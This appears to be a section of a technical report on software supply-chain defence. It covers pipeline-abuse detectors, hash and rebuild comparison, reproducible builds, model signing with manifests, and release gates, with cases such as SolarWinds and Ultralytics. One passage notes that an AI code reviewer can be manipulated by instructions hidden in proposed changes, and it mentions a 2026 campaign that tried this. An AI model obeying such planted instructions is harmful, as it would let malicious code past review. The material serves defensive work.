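MITRE leaves the thresholds to each organisation. They include the time between a proposal and its build, the permitted triggers, the rate of access to secrets, and the entropy of the artifact, which measures how random its bytes look. Entropy is hard for AI companies to use because compressed container images and many weight files look almost random anyway. A team would have to measure it in logs and small text files instead of whole releases. MITRE's strategy would also have helped little with the stolen-credential releases, which came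 from inside accounts rather than forks.

Elastic, which sells search and security software, has a much narrower rule called *GitHub Actions Unusual Bot Push to Repository*. It raises an alert when GitHub's built-in workflow account pushes to a repository it hasn't pushed to within a set period. The reviewer then looks for new workflow files and for similar pushes elsewhere in the organisation. Elastic rates the rule low severity and lists the false positives it expects: workflows that reformat code or update version numbers, automatic merges of library updates, and jobs that publish a website.

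A first-time rule flags only the account's first push to a repository within the period, so repositories with busy automation get the least protection. The rule also matches only one account name. Trivy's release came from the project's own service account, `aqua-bot`, which the rule doesn't cover.

Elastic's prototype uses a language model, Claude, to review code changes. According to Elastic, the program first selects changed files that affect the pipeline, such as workflow definitions, build scripts and lock files. It then searches the changes in each file for more than 50 suspicious patterns. The matches are advisory, so a change goes to Claude even if it has none, along with details about the author and the commit. Claude returns a verdict with a severity, its reasons and a recommendation. By default the tool only raises alerts, but a team can set it to block a proposed change.

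The project includes 19 malicious examples and 4 benign ones, with automated tests of the patterns. Four benign examples are far too few to estimate the false-alarm rate. A tool that wrongly flagged half of all benign cases would still pass all four about once in 16 tries (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). The malicious examples are modelled on known incidents and attack tools, so they don't show how well the tool would detect new kinds of attack.

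Help Net Security's *Open-source CI/CD abuse detector guards against stolen credential attacks* also describes practical limits. The tool reads at most 10,000 characters of each file's diff, so a team could have a person review longer ones. Elastic offers it as a prototype outside its product range, with limited support. The tool checks direct pushes to the main branch after they land, when an altered workflow may already be running. It is itself a workflow in the repository, so an intruder with an owner's token could remove it. The model also reads text written by whoever made the change, and that text could be used to manipulate it. Elastic notes that a campaign in February 2026 tried to manipulate AI code reviewers with instructions hidden in its proposed changes.

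If an intruder with two stolen accounts changes only ordinary application code, all three detectors will probably raise no alert. The one inexpensive measure left is to send every engineer a daily list of the merges, approvals and releases made in her name, since she can quickly spot any that aren't hers. The list has to go somewhere that can't be opened with her work password.

### How often agents change pipeline files

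Detectors that flag pipeline changes are practical only if such changes are fairly rare, and coding agents could make them more common. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) examined pull requests by five agents in popular open-source repositories, using a dataset from October 2025, and found that pipeline files account for 3.25% of the agents' file changes.

That figure is too high for pipeline files alone because it covers all files in YAML, a text format for many kinds of settings (23,161 of 711,923 changes). Only 7,817 changes, about 1.1% of the total, concerned CI services, and 96.77% of those were for GitHub Actions.

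For planning reviews, the share of pull requests is more useful than the share of files. Of 33,580 pull requests, 2,383 changed a CI file, or about 7%. If agents at the invented company opened 200 pull requests a day, reviewers would need to check the pipeline change in about 14 of them. At ten minutes each, that would take a little over two hours. A program could shorten the work by selecting the changes that affect triggers, permissions, secrets or the source repository.

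Maintainers merged 67.77% of the pull requests that changed CI files and 71.80% of the others. Builds succeeded at almost the same rate in both groups, 75.59% and 74.87%. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code and that most may not need extra scrutiny. That seems fair as a finding about whether the workflows run, but it is weak grounds for skipping a security review, because a workflow with too many permissions also runs successfully, as did the scans with the malicious Trivy action.

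## Comparing artifacts by hash and by independent rebuild

A build that finishes without errors can still produce the wrong artifact. To check, a team can compare the artifact's digest with one on record, or build the same commit again on a separate machine and compare the results. Comparing digests takes seconds. Rebuilding needs far more preparation, but it can reveal tampering during the build.

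### What a matching digest proves

SHA-256, the most common hash function for this purpose, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different digest. There are 2^256 possible digests, so if somebody hashed a trillion different files, the probability that any two shared a digest would be about

(10^12)² ÷ (2 × 2^256) ≈ 4 × 10^−54.

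Nobody has published a way to create such a pair on purpose either. Researchers have created them for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so a build log shouldn't rely on those.

For practical purposes, two files with the same digest contain the same bytes. A match doesn't mean that the bytes are safe. The malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0, for example, matched its build record. A digest also doesn't show which source code the bytes came from. Showing that requires a separate record from the build service, such as signed provenance.

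The recorded digest also has to come from somewhere an intruder can't reach. If a team downloads a file and its published digest from the same server, an intruder who controls that server can replace both.

### Digests against tags

Whoever controls a registry or repository can usually point a tag or version name at different content, as the intruders did with Trivy's version tags. A server configured to run "chatbot-server, version 1.8" will run whatever image has that label when it downloads. If the configuration gives the image's digest instead, the server gets exactly that image or reports an error.

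A container image's digest is the hash of its manifest, a short file that lists the digest of each part of the image. Changing any part therefore changes the manifest and the image's digest. OpenTelemetry's *OCI*, part of a standard vocabulary for monitoring data, defines the manifest's digest as the one by which the image is known.

The same idea works for source code. At the September 2025 summit, Rahman and colleagues heard from teams that refer to third-party GitHub Actions by commit hash instead of by tag. But a fixed hash also keeps out security fixes until someone updates it, so the team needs a routine for proposing and reviewing updates.

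Two different digests for the same version name are a useful warning sign. *A Build Artifact Changed*, a guide from Stairwell, which sells file-history tools, says this finding settles most investigations of an unexplained artifact, but it gives no figures. The reasoning is sound up to a point, since anyone can type a version number into a file but can't choose its hash. However, an innocent rebuild of the same version may well have a new digest too.

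### Building one commit twice

To interpret a rebuild, the team needs both the artifact digest and the input digest, which is a single hash of all the recorded build inputs. There are four possible results.

| | Artifact digest unchanged | Artifact digest changed |
|---|---|---|
| Input digest unchanged | a true repeat | an unrepeatable build, an unrecorded input or tampering |
| Input digest changed | the change had no effect on the artifact | an ordinary new version, if somebody approved the inputs |

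If neither digest changed, the result is worth keeping in the log as evidence that this workflow is repeatable.

If the inputs are the same and the artifact is different, the workflow's history matters most. Another change is uninformative if the workflow's digest changes every time. Suppose 48 of the invented company's 50 workflows are repeatable, and its 26 daily re-runs use unchanged inputs and are spread evenly across the workflows. The other two workflows would then cause about one mismatch a day, and the 48 should cause none, so a mismatch from one of the 48 deserves an immediate look. Stairwell also checks timing, because an artifact that appeared before the build that supposedly produced it must have arrived some other way.

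When the inputs change but the artifact doesn't, the cause is worth checking. It may be harmless, such as an edited comment in the workflow file. But suppose the chatbot's team changes the system prompt, which each build copies into the image, and the new image has the same digest as the old one. The new image can't contain the new prompt. The build may have reused a stored copy or failed silently, like the jobs at TELUS. If the missing change was a security fix, the servers are still vulnerable.

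When both digests change, an approved change can hide an unapproved one, because everyone expects a new digest that day. Comparing the new artifact with yesterday's doesn't help, so the team needs a second artifact built from today's inputs to compare it with.

### Why honest builds differ

Many builds give a different digest each time for reasons unrelated to security. OpenNET's *В Debian утверждена обязательная поддержка воспроизводимых сборок пакетов*, a Russian news report, lists the usual causes, most of which are simple to fix.

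| Cause | How it changes the artifact | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | the build writes the current time into a file | use the commit's date |
| File order | one machine lists the files in a different order from another | sort them by name |
| Build paths | the artifact contains the folder in which the build ran | always use the same folder, or remove the path |
| Random values | a tool generates a new identifier for each build | use a fixed starting value |
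| Unpinned dependencies | the build downloads whichever version is newest | list exact versions and hashes |
| Different tools | another compiler version generates different machine code | record the tools and install the same ones |

Race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first, are harder to fix because they may appear only occasionally.

A build is reproducible if any party can recreate the specified artifacts bit for bit using the same source code, build environment and build instructions. Levsen (2026) gives this definition, which the field uses, in *reproduce.debian.net*, and names timestamps as the most common obstacle, followed by build paths.

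When two builds don't match, the program diffoscope can unpack both and locate the difference. Some teams strip out known harmless differences before they compare, but this can discard useful evidence. A message from Debian's release team (2026) describes packages in which the only visible difference is a build identifier. The real difference was stripped before the comparison and probably survives only in separate debugging packages, which the automated test doesn't compare. Levsen also notes, on a slide about the causes of differences between builds, that they might include backdoors.

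### How much of Debian reproduces

Debian, a free operating system that volunteers assemble from tens of thousands of software packages, has the longest record of work on reproducible builds. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), 24% of its packages were reproducible in the first mass rebuild, in September 2013. Fixes to a few widely used build tools raised that to 67% by January 2014.

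In May 2026, Levsen reported 97.2% for the next release, "forky", on standard 64-bit PC processors, with 512 source packages still failing. The figure for the current release, "trixie", was 95.6%. For trixie's security updates, which people install most urgently, the figure was lower, at 82.7%, although only 15 source packages failed.

These percentages come from rebuilding the packages that Debian distributes, using a file that records the original build environment. An older test builds each package twice in deliberately different environments to find out what could make the results differ. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project behind much of this work, reported in January that Debian was moving its acceptance checks from the older test to the newer one. The newer test is more relevant to detecting tampering because it checks the files that users install.

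OpenNET gives a much lower figure, 75.7%, for the branch in which Debian prepares its next release. That figure counts the 7,952 of 37,809 packages that failed to compile as failures to reproduce. Another 1,141 compiled but did not match. Without the compile failures, the rate is about 96%, close to Levsen's. A detector should also separate the two groups, because a rebuild that fails to compile produces no artifact to compare.

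OSnews' *Debian embraces reproducible builds* quotes the Debian release team's decision that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". The team now blocks new packages that can't be reproduced and existing ones that stop being reproducible, but grants exceptions on request.

Other collections of software vary widely. Cannon (2026) points out in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that PyPI, on which much AI software depends, has no defined way to do reproducible builds. He thinks PyPI could add one without extra work for the people who upload packages.

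### Two builders, one commit

Once a build is reproducible, a second builder can serve as a detector. The pseudocode below shows the procedure for a released artifact A.

```
on release of artifact A from commit C:
    on builder 2, with its own accounts and its own runner image:
        fetch C from the repository on the approved list
        fetch each dependency and base image by its approved digest
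        build artifact B

    if the build fails:                  result = "not checked"
    else if digest(B) equals digest(A):  result = "match"
    else:
        result = "mismatch"
        keep both artifacts and raise an alert
```

The second builder should take its source from the approved list, not from the first builder's record. For LiteLLM 1.107.0, that record named the lookalike repository, so a rebuilder that followed it would have fetched the same malicious code and might well have reported a match. A rebuilder that looked for that version in the real repository would have either built a different artifact or found that the version didn't exist.

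The two builders also have to be separate in practice. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of taking over each builder in a given year. The chance of taking over both is 0.01% if the two events are independent, but about 1% if one administrator's password opens both.

In June 2026, Reproducible Builds reported on two working examples. Bastin and Galowicz describe how the DevGuard project builds its container images on GitHub Actions and again on a GitLab installation on German government infrastructure, then compares the digests. They argue that this protects against build tampering better than provenance alone. They have a point, because the builder produces the provenance, and a compromised builder might sign a false statement.

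The other example is a demonstration for Debian called repro-threshold. Before the computer installs a package, the program asks two independent rebuilders for a signed confirmation that they reproduced it. The installation goes ahead only if every package that the new one depends on is also reproducible. This makes the last few per cent important. If 97.2% of packages reproduce and the failures are spread at random, an installation of 30 packages succeeds with probability

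0.972³⁰ ≈ 0.43.

Failures probably aren't random, so the real figure may be higher. Still, anyone who turned this on today would have to exempt some packages, and an intruder would look for those packages.

A second builder can't detect a malicious change that is already in the inputs. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library, is the standard example. Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues (2025), in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03*, note that the attacker altered the build scripts, which put the backdoor into the compiled artifact. A second builder running the same scripts would have produced the same backdoor and reported a match.

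Muto and Suzaki make a related objection in *Attestable Build Chain*, also in the June report. A rebuild can faithfully repeat a build that used the wrong tools or inputs. They propose recording which files each build actually reads, in a form that outsiders can verify without rebuilding. Such a record could reveal an unexpected compiler, but it would help less if the expected compiler had been replaced before anyone recorded its correct hash.

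Rebuilding every build would double the invented company's computing bill for builds. If 200 of its 2,400 daily builds reach production and each takes ten minutes, rebuilding only those would take about 33 machine-hours a day.

### Baselines and parallel builds at the 2025 summits

Companies have found reproducible builds harder to adopt than Debian has. Lin and colleagues recorded the views of 18 practitioners from 17 organisations in March 2025. Some thought anyone willing to do the work could achieve reproducible builds. Others doubted that producing identical outputs was worth the trouble and preferred provenance. One suggested that a team that can't reproduce its artifacts should at least make sure it can rebuild them.

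Participants also discussed a method that needs fewer resources: comparing each build with the project's own history. A program flags differences from past builds, and a developer who knows the project decides whether they matter. Participants thought the developer's judgment was unavoidable. They also discussed keeping all build data for the life of a project, which takes a lot of storage if the project is large.

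Stairwell's guide suggests comparing file size and the list of libraries that a program loads. A legitimate rebuild rarely changes the list, so an extra library is suspicious. The guide compares file size with the previous three or four builds so that normal drift isn't mistaken for an attack. If earlier rebuilds of the chatbot image from the same inputs came to 412.31, 412.31 and 412.32 megabytes, and the latest is 414.90, a new timestamp can't explain the extra 2.6 megabytes. A careful intruder could keep the size the same, though, so a normal size is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the build.

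By September 2025 the discussion had moved on to parallel builds, which participants presented to Rahman and colleagues as a new idea. They said that running the same build in two places and comparing the results could reveal a misconfiguration or a compromise. In the same session they agreed that few teams can use reproducible builds consistently, and that reproducibility alone isn't enough for strong security.

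How well rebuild comparison works depends largely on how well a team can isolate its builds. A hermetic build is cut off from changes on the machine that runs it, so the same source and settings always give the same output. Hamer, Morrison and colleagues (2026), in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, report that some of the 12 participants from six US government agencies had succeeded in isolating builds, while others struggled to restrict access without shutting out remote workers. All three summits were small, closed discussions, and none measured how often a comparison had caught anything.

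### Would a second builder have exposed SolarWinds?

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In the attack that came to light in December 2020, an implant on the company's build platform altered the source code during the build, while the code in the repository stayed clean. Customers then installed the altered product as a normal update.

Cannon cites SolarWinds to argue that the benefit of independent rebuilds is real. A clean second builder would have compiled the unaltered source and produced a different artifact. The mismatch would have existed from the first malicious build, provided three conditions were met.

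The build had to be reproducible. If its digest changed every time anyway, the mismatch would have looked like all the others.

The second builder had to be free of the implant. If the company had copied the second builder from the first, or if the intruders could reach both through the same accounts, the two could have produced identical malicious artifacts.

A rebuild also requires access to the source code. Outsiders can rebuild Debian because its source code is public. SolarWinds' product was proprietary, so the company would have had to run the second builder itself or give its source code to a third party.

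With all three in place, a second builder would very probably have exposed the attack. Nobody can say how long the company would have taken to act, since a first mismatch is easy to blame on a misconfigured machine.

A signature would not have helped against the SolarWinds attack. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, mentions the attack as a case of leaked signing keys, but SLSA's account describes an implant in the build platform. An intruder who alters the code before the company signs it doesn't need the key, because the company's own signature then covers the malicious version.

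### Why teams don't rebuild model weights

Training is a kind of build that takes code and data as inputs and produces a file of weights. A second team could train the model again and compare digests, but the digests would almost never match.

One reason is that computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of additions can affect the sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers for 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004. Adding from left to right gives 1.00, because each 0.004 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Training spreads large sums over thousands of processor cores, which may finish in a different order each time. A tiny difference in one step changes the next step, and after many steps most of the weights differ slightly.

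Training also uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. A team can make these numbers repeatable by fixing the seed. It can also choose settings that force a fixed order of addition, but these usually slow training, and the result may still change with a different chip or software version. For a large model, a second training run would also cost as much as the first.

A mismatch after retraining is therefore not evidence of tampering. Instead, the team records the digest of the weights when training ends and checks every later copy against it. This detects a swapped or altered file, but not interference with the training run, because in that case the recorded digest is computed from the compromised weights.

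Some later steps are easier to repeat. Converting weights to another file format, or storing them with fewer bits per number to save memory, takes much less computation and often gives the same output every time. A second machine can repeat such a step from the recorded weights and compare the outputs.

### Hashing a model stored in many files

A large model usually consists of several weight files, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads. All of them matter, since a changed tokenizer can alter the model's answers even if the weights are the same. CoSAI recommends signing a manifest, which lists all the files with their hashes, rather than signing each file separately, because users would then have to collect and check many signatures.

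A manifest for a small model might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| File | Hash at signing | Hash on the server |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 7b1e | 7b1e |
| tokenizer.json | 3e68 | 3e68 |
| weights-1.safetensors | c04d | c04d |
| weights-2.safetensors | 91fa | 5d27 |

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of a free tool for this purpose, describes the check. The program first verifies the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. Here the check fails because the second weight file changed, as the table shows. It would also fail if somebody swapped the contents of the two weight files, because the manifest ties each hash to a file name. The team should also reject files that aren't in the manifest, since an extra file could contain code.

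Hashing the manifest gives a root hash, one short value that identifies the whole model in a build record or deployment log. The input digest is made the same way, by hashing a dataset's list of files.

Hashing files separately also saves time because several can be hashed in parallel. At 1 gigabyte a second, one process takes a little over two minutes to hash a 131-gigabyte model. Eight processes could do it in about 16 seconds if the disk can read fast enough. For extremely large files, CoSAI suggests hashing portions separately. A manifest of portions has a different root hash from a manifest of whole files, so the team should record which method it used.

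### The OMS specification and its users

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for these signatures in June 2025. The signature is a separate file, so publishers don't have to modify or repackage the model (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The format works with any type of model and can also cover datasets.

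A publisher can sign with a company certificate, a certificate it issued itself or a plain cryptographic key. It can also use Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate after the signer logs in, so there is no long-term key to steal. With any of these methods, the person checking has to know whose signature to expect, because an intruder can produce a valid signature in their own name.

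NVIDIA is the best-documented user. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing datasets and models, has also tried the format. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says at one point that Kaggle has integrated it, but elsewhere calls the work a prototype and an experiment, so it's unclear how many Kaggle models are signed. Nearly all the evidence of adoption comes from the organisations that developed the format. The tool's listing still classed version 1.1.1, from October 2025, as alpha software.

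NVIDIA signs its models just before publication. CoSAI warns that a malicious insider, or an intruder using an insider's account, could alter a model after training but before it is signed. It therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again on publication. Verifying a model at download won't catch a file that is later replaced on the server, so CoSAI would ideally repeat the verification immediately before the model is loaded into memory.

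Signing through Sigstore also helps a company notice releases it didn't approve. Every signature goes into an append-only public log, which the company can monitor for its own name. If an entry appears when nobody was releasing a model, somebody is probably using one of the company's accounts without permission. This works only for signatures made through Sigstore with its public log. An intruder who copies a company's long-term key can sign a model on their own machine without creating a log entry.

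## Checking a release before it goes live

Hashes and signatures keep a bad release out of production only if a program, called the gate, checks them and can refuse the release. The gate follows the same four records that an investigator would, but before users get the software.

### The checks and their order

Suppose somebody asks to deploy "chatbot-server, version 1.9" to production. The gate works like this:

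```
function gate(name, environment):
    digest = look up name in the registry

    record = the provenance for digest
    if record is missing:                            refuse
    if no trusted builder signed record:             refuse

    for each field in expected_values(name):
        if record has a different value:             refuse

    for each test or approval that environment requires:
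        if no valid signed result names this digest: refuse

    deploy digest
```

The lookup comes first because a version name can point to a different image a minute later. Every step after it, including deployment, uses the digest. If the gate checked the digest but the servers then fetched "version 1.9" by name, somebody could move the name in between, and the servers would run an image that the gate had not checked.

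Anyone can write a provenance record that names the right repository, so the gate has to check the signature before the content. With Sigstore, the CI service proves which workflow is running, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for it. The gate then checks that the certificate belongs to a trusted workflow.

For the comparison, SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* recommends keeping a list of trusted builders, each with its SLSA level. A higher level means the builder's provenance is harder to forge. The documentation for an in-toto software library, *package v1*, defines a builder as everything people have to trust to run the build and record it faithfully. An intruder inside the builder, as at SolarWinds, could therefore get genuine provenance for a malicious artifact.

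The in-toto framework is most useful for checking tests and approvals. It defines signed statements about supply chain steps, such as "this image passed the security scan", and each statement identifies its artifact by digest. SLSA provenance is one kind of in-toto statement. A team can also write an in-toto layout, which lists the required steps, who may perform each one, and what inputs and outputs each one may have. The gate can then detect that a scan is missing or that the wrong team signed it. GitHub links a deployment approval to a run, so a team that uses those approvals has to add a statement that connects the run to the digest.

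### A provenance record, compared twice

A shortened record for the chatbot could look like this. The field names come from SLSA's recommended schema, and the values are invented and simplified.

```
{
  "subject": [{ "name": "chatbot-server",
                "digest": { "sha256": "c81f..." } }],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "github-workflow",
      "externalParameters": {
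        "repository": "example/chatbot",
        "ref": "refs/heads/main",
        "workflow": ".github/workflows/release.yml" },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "digest": { "gitCommit": "4e1a..." } } ] },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "github-hosted" } } }
}
```

The `subject` is the artifact. The `externalParameters` are the choices that the person requesting the build could make, and `resolvedDependencies` lists what the build fetched, including the source commit.

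Here is the gate's comparison for this build and for another one later the same day:

| Field | Expected | Build at 14:00 | Build at 17:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | `example/chatbot` | matches | matches |
| Branch | `refs/heads/main` | matches | `refs/heads/fix-trim` |
| Commit | approved, on main | 4e1a, approved | 77d0, not approved |
| Workflow | `release.yml` | matches | matches |
| Builder | `github-hosted` | matches | matches |
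| Result | | continue to tests and approvals | refuse |

A developer starts the release workflow by hand on her own branch to test a fix. The build's provenance record is accurate and its signature is valid, but the build fails the check because releases are expected to come from a different branch. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* warns that a signature alone doesn't make the external parameters acceptable, so a verifier has to compare them with expected values. Once a colleague has approved the fix and the developer has merged it, a new build will pass.

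As with a second builder, the expected values must come from an approved list, not from the release's own record. Otherwise a release from LiteLLM's lookalike repository would pass. An intruder might also try to edit the expected values, and SLSA suggests three defences. The producer can require two authorised people to approve each edit. Users can approve each edit themselves, as they do when a known server's fingerprint changes. Or the package name can be permanently tied to one repository, so that nobody can edit the expected values.

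These checks reveal little about the condition of the build machine or the quality of the libraries. When SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 of its specification in November 2025, tracks for the build environment and dependencies were still in development.

### Where to put the gate

| Place | What it can refuse | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment approval in the CI service | a deployment job that no reviewer has approved | anything that somebody deploys from outside the CI service |
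| Package registry | an upload without acceptable provenance | an artifact already in the registry that nobody decided to release |
| Admission check on the cluster | any container without the required evidence | files that the program downloads after it starts |

Deployment approvals in the CI service are the easiest to set up, but reviewers approve a job, and the code it runs can change afterwards. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) points to workflows that fetch a branch by name after approval and run whatever is on it at that moment. GitHub's rule about which branches may deploy also had a gap until December 2025. For some pull requests, it checked one branch while the workflow ran from another.

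A registry can require that packages come from a particular workflow. PyPI offers this as Trusted Publishing, in which the workflow gets a short-lived credential instead of a permanent password. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), a team can put its publishing job in a GitHub environment that needs a reviewer, but PyPI requires that environment only if the team also enters it in its PyPI settings. Otherwise, a job that skips the environment could still publish without review. PyPI gave no warning about the mismatch at the time, though it planned to change this.

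A cluster, which is a group of servers that one system manages, runs an admission check whenever somebody asks to start a container. This check is the best single place to block an unauthorised release because every container has to pass it, however it arrived. Google Cloud's *Securing deployments* lists typical uses, such as checking which build system made an image and whether the image may move from development to the next environment. The check doesn't cover weights or prompts that a program fetches later, so the program has to verify those when it loads them.

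Checksums provide little protection unless a mismatch blocks the release. The release process for Gavrilov and Ylli's application records two checksums for each file, but nothing verifies either of them before installation. The account that uploads the file also writes the checksums, so an intruder using that account could replace the file and both checksums. The team believes each missing check could be added in one step.

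### Google's gate on Borg

Binary Authorization for Borg, an admission check for Google's internal cluster system, is one of the best-documented large release gates. Every service on Borg runs under its own identity, which its programs use to get data from other services. According to Google's May 2024 description, a service's owners write a policy specifying which code and configuration may run under its identity. Policy changes require review, like any other code change.

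When somebody submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy before issuing the certificate that proves the job's identity. Borg doesn't start a job that fails this check, even if the person submitting it normally has permission to deploy. By default, an image must trace back to readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months. The code must also come from a set location in the source repository, which generally means somebody has reviewed it. Services without access to sensitive data can have looser policies, and a few have none.

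Google also checks jobs after they start. At least once a day, a program compares running jobs with the current policies and notifies the owners of any that do not comply. This finds jobs that started through the emergency override and jobs that passed an older policy but would fail the current one.

The policy belongs to the service's identity rather than to the code, so Borg can allow an image in testing and refuse the same image in production.

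Lees and Chuvakin write that Google first ran the check in dry-run mode, which logs violations without blocking anything. This exposed many existing problems, but the operations team spent more time on repairs than on prevention. For new projects, Google now usually tests the rules briefly, then enforces the policy from the start. For companies with existing systems, Lees and Chuvakin still recommend starting with a dry run, then requiring a signature from the trusted build system, and adding scans and other approvals later.

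Borg launches more than 4 billion containers a week, or about 6,600 a second, so a high launch rate evidently doesn't rule out such a gate. It is harder to judge how well the gate works, because neither document gives the number of deployments it has blocked or the share of those that were unauthorised. Google also sells a version of the product.

### Building once, and what it says about late rebuilds

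Test results and approvals refer to one digest, so they are worth little if production runs a different artifact. Gavrilov and Ylli compare two ways to move a release from testing to production. A team can rebuild the same commit in each environment, or it can build the artifact once and promote it, which means deploying the same bytes to each environment in turn.

Rebuilding a container image rarely gives the same bytes. Gavrilov and Ylli cite a study in which Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt 1,096 images from their original definitions. Only 70 of the rebuilt images had the same library versions as the originals, and 4 were identical byte for byte. A gate that required test results for the exact digest in production would have rejected the other 1,092.

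Promotion works only if the artifact contains nothing specific to one environment. Passwords and addresses have to stay outside it, and each server fetches them when it starts. The chatbot's image includes the system prompt, so testing and production would have to use the same prompt. If the team wants to change the prompt without changing the image, it should store the prompt separately, with its own digest and approval.

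Keeping passwords out of the artifact also means the release engineer doesn't need to know them. But deployed code can read whatever its server can read, so anyone who can deploy arbitrary code can still get the passwords indirectly. Gavrilov and Ylli conclude that this keeps the passwords from the engineer only if the deployment step verifies what it deploys.

Promotion makes the signal of a rebuilt commit much stronger. The release workflow builds each commit once, before testing. After the approval, the release needs no further build, so the detector can use a very simple rule:

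```
on each new release build:
    if its commit already has an approved artifact:
        alert "late rebuild"
```

Under the earlier scoring, a rollback that rebuilt last week's commit scored 9 points and caused a false alarm. With promotion, the engineer deploys last week's artifact without a build, so there is no false alarm. A few late rebuilds are still legitimate, mostly to pick up a security fix in the base image, and those should come with an approval of the new image.

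The gate gives some protection even if nobody reads the alert. If an intruder re-runs an approved build with a changed input, the new artifact has a different digest from the one that was tested and approved, so the gate blocks it.

Approvals for artifacts need an end date. An image from last year may contain a weakness discovered since, and its approval would still match. The team can withdraw the approval when it learns of the weakness, or set a maximum age for approved artifacts.

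The case for promotion rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Gavrilov and Ylli never ran their application without promotion, so they can't compare the two approaches. Their pipeline also doesn't check that production gets the file the team tested, and the team relies on a person to pick the right one from the archive.

### Ultralytics: two routes, one of them with valid provenance

In December 2024, intruders published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision with about 60 million downloads, according to ReversingLabs. They used two routes, so the case is a test of what provenance can detect. The table combines PyPI's analysis with the order of releases from ReversingLabs.

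| Versions | Route | Provenance | What a gate would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | the project's own workflow, after the intruder tampered with its build cache | valid | accept |
| 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | direct upload with an API token | none | refuse, if it required provenance |

A build cache stores files from earlier builds to save time. The intruder planted malicious files there and so got the project's real workflow to build and publish the first two versions. The repository, workflow and builder were all as expected, so checking them would not have revealed the attack.

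If the build was reproducible, a second builder without the shared cache could have exposed the tampering by producing a different artifact. PyPI recommends a simpler measure, which is to avoid shared caches in release builds.

The provenance still helped the investigators by showing that the packages had been published through the workflow and not with a stolen token. The malicious code must therefore have been in the repository or added during the build, which left far fewer places to search.

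The intruder published the later pair of versions with a token that nobody had revoked. PyPI thinks the token may have been left over from before the project switched to Trusted Publishing. These versions had no provenance and no matching activity in the repository. PyPI accepted them because it lets projects use both tokens and Trusted Publishing. It allows both because Trusted Publishing doesn't work on every platform.

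A user's installer could have refused the later pair of releases if it had known that Ultralytics normally publishes with provenance. PyPI expects this kind of attack to become less effective once installers record what to expect. PyPI also suggests an earlier warning sign, which is a token that goes unused for a long time while the project keeps releasing through Trusted Publishing. Such a token can probably be revoked.

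So provenance separates two of the four malicious versions from the genuine ones. It can show that a package didn't come from the usual pipeline, but not that the pipeline itself was free of tampering.

### Missing evidence and emergency overrides

The token uploads would pass any gate that allows releases without provenance, because an intruder who can't forge provenance could just omit it. Refusing such releases is the safer default for production, but it also blocks legitimate releases that lack provenance.

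Suppose the invented company sends 200 releases a day to production, and 1% lack some evidence for an innocent reason, such as a signing request that timed out. The gate would then block 2 good releases a day, and most would pass on a second attempt. An outage of the signing service would be worse, because it would block about 8 releases an hour, and one of them might be the fix for another outage.

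The company can reduce the cost without letting unknown software in:

- Servers keep running what they already run while the gate is unavailable.
- The gate stores its past decisions, so an engineer can return to an artifact that passed last week and whose approval is still valid.
- A new artifact without complete evidence can go to test servers, as long as no users reach them.

The gate should also report missing evidence and contradictory evidence differently, because the program can try again if a record is missing, but somebody needs to investigate if the record names the wrong repository.

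The emergency override covers everything else. Google uses its override for outages and as a backup in case the gate fails. The logged justification and the notifications help only if somebody follows them up, so the override should cover a single digest and expire, for example after 24 hours. By then the team should have either approved the emergency version properly or replaced it. The team should also track the number of overrides. If one release in ten needs one, engineers have stopped treating it as an emergency measure, and an intruder's use of it would be hard to notice.

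### Approvals that no longer cover what runs

An approval can become wrong even if nobody changes the approved file. Hossen gives the example of a workflow that runs Terraform, a tool that creates cloud servers and permissions from descriptions in text files. A reviewer approves the workflow file, and the gate stores its hash. Then somebody edits one of the Terraform files so that the deployed program can write to a storage area it could previously only read. The workflow file's hash hasn't changed, so the gate accepts the run, and the program gets a permission that nobody approved.

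Hossen uses the term "authority set" for all the repository files that a run is configured to read. An approval is sound if it covers every file in the set, and exact if it also covers nothing else. The table shows how later edits to the repository affect an approval.

| What the approval covers | After an edit to another file that the run reads | After an unrelated edit |
|---|---|---|
| the workflow file only | still valid, wrongly | still valid |
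| the authority set | no longer valid | still valid |
| the whole commit | no longer valid | no longer valid |

Tying approval to the whole commit works best for a single release, because the run can use exactly the commit the reviewer saw. It doesn't suit a standing approval, such as permission for a coding agent to run the same deployment command whenever it needs to, because that approval would end with the next commit.

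To find out how often the problem arises, Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories. Developers changed at least one file in the authority set in 542 commits. In 296 of those (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same, so a check of its hash would not have detected the change. All of these changes were ordinary development. One repository accounts for 130 of the 296 cases, and without it the share is 43.6%. Hossen looked specifically for workflows that depend on other files, so these figures don't apply to workflows in general.

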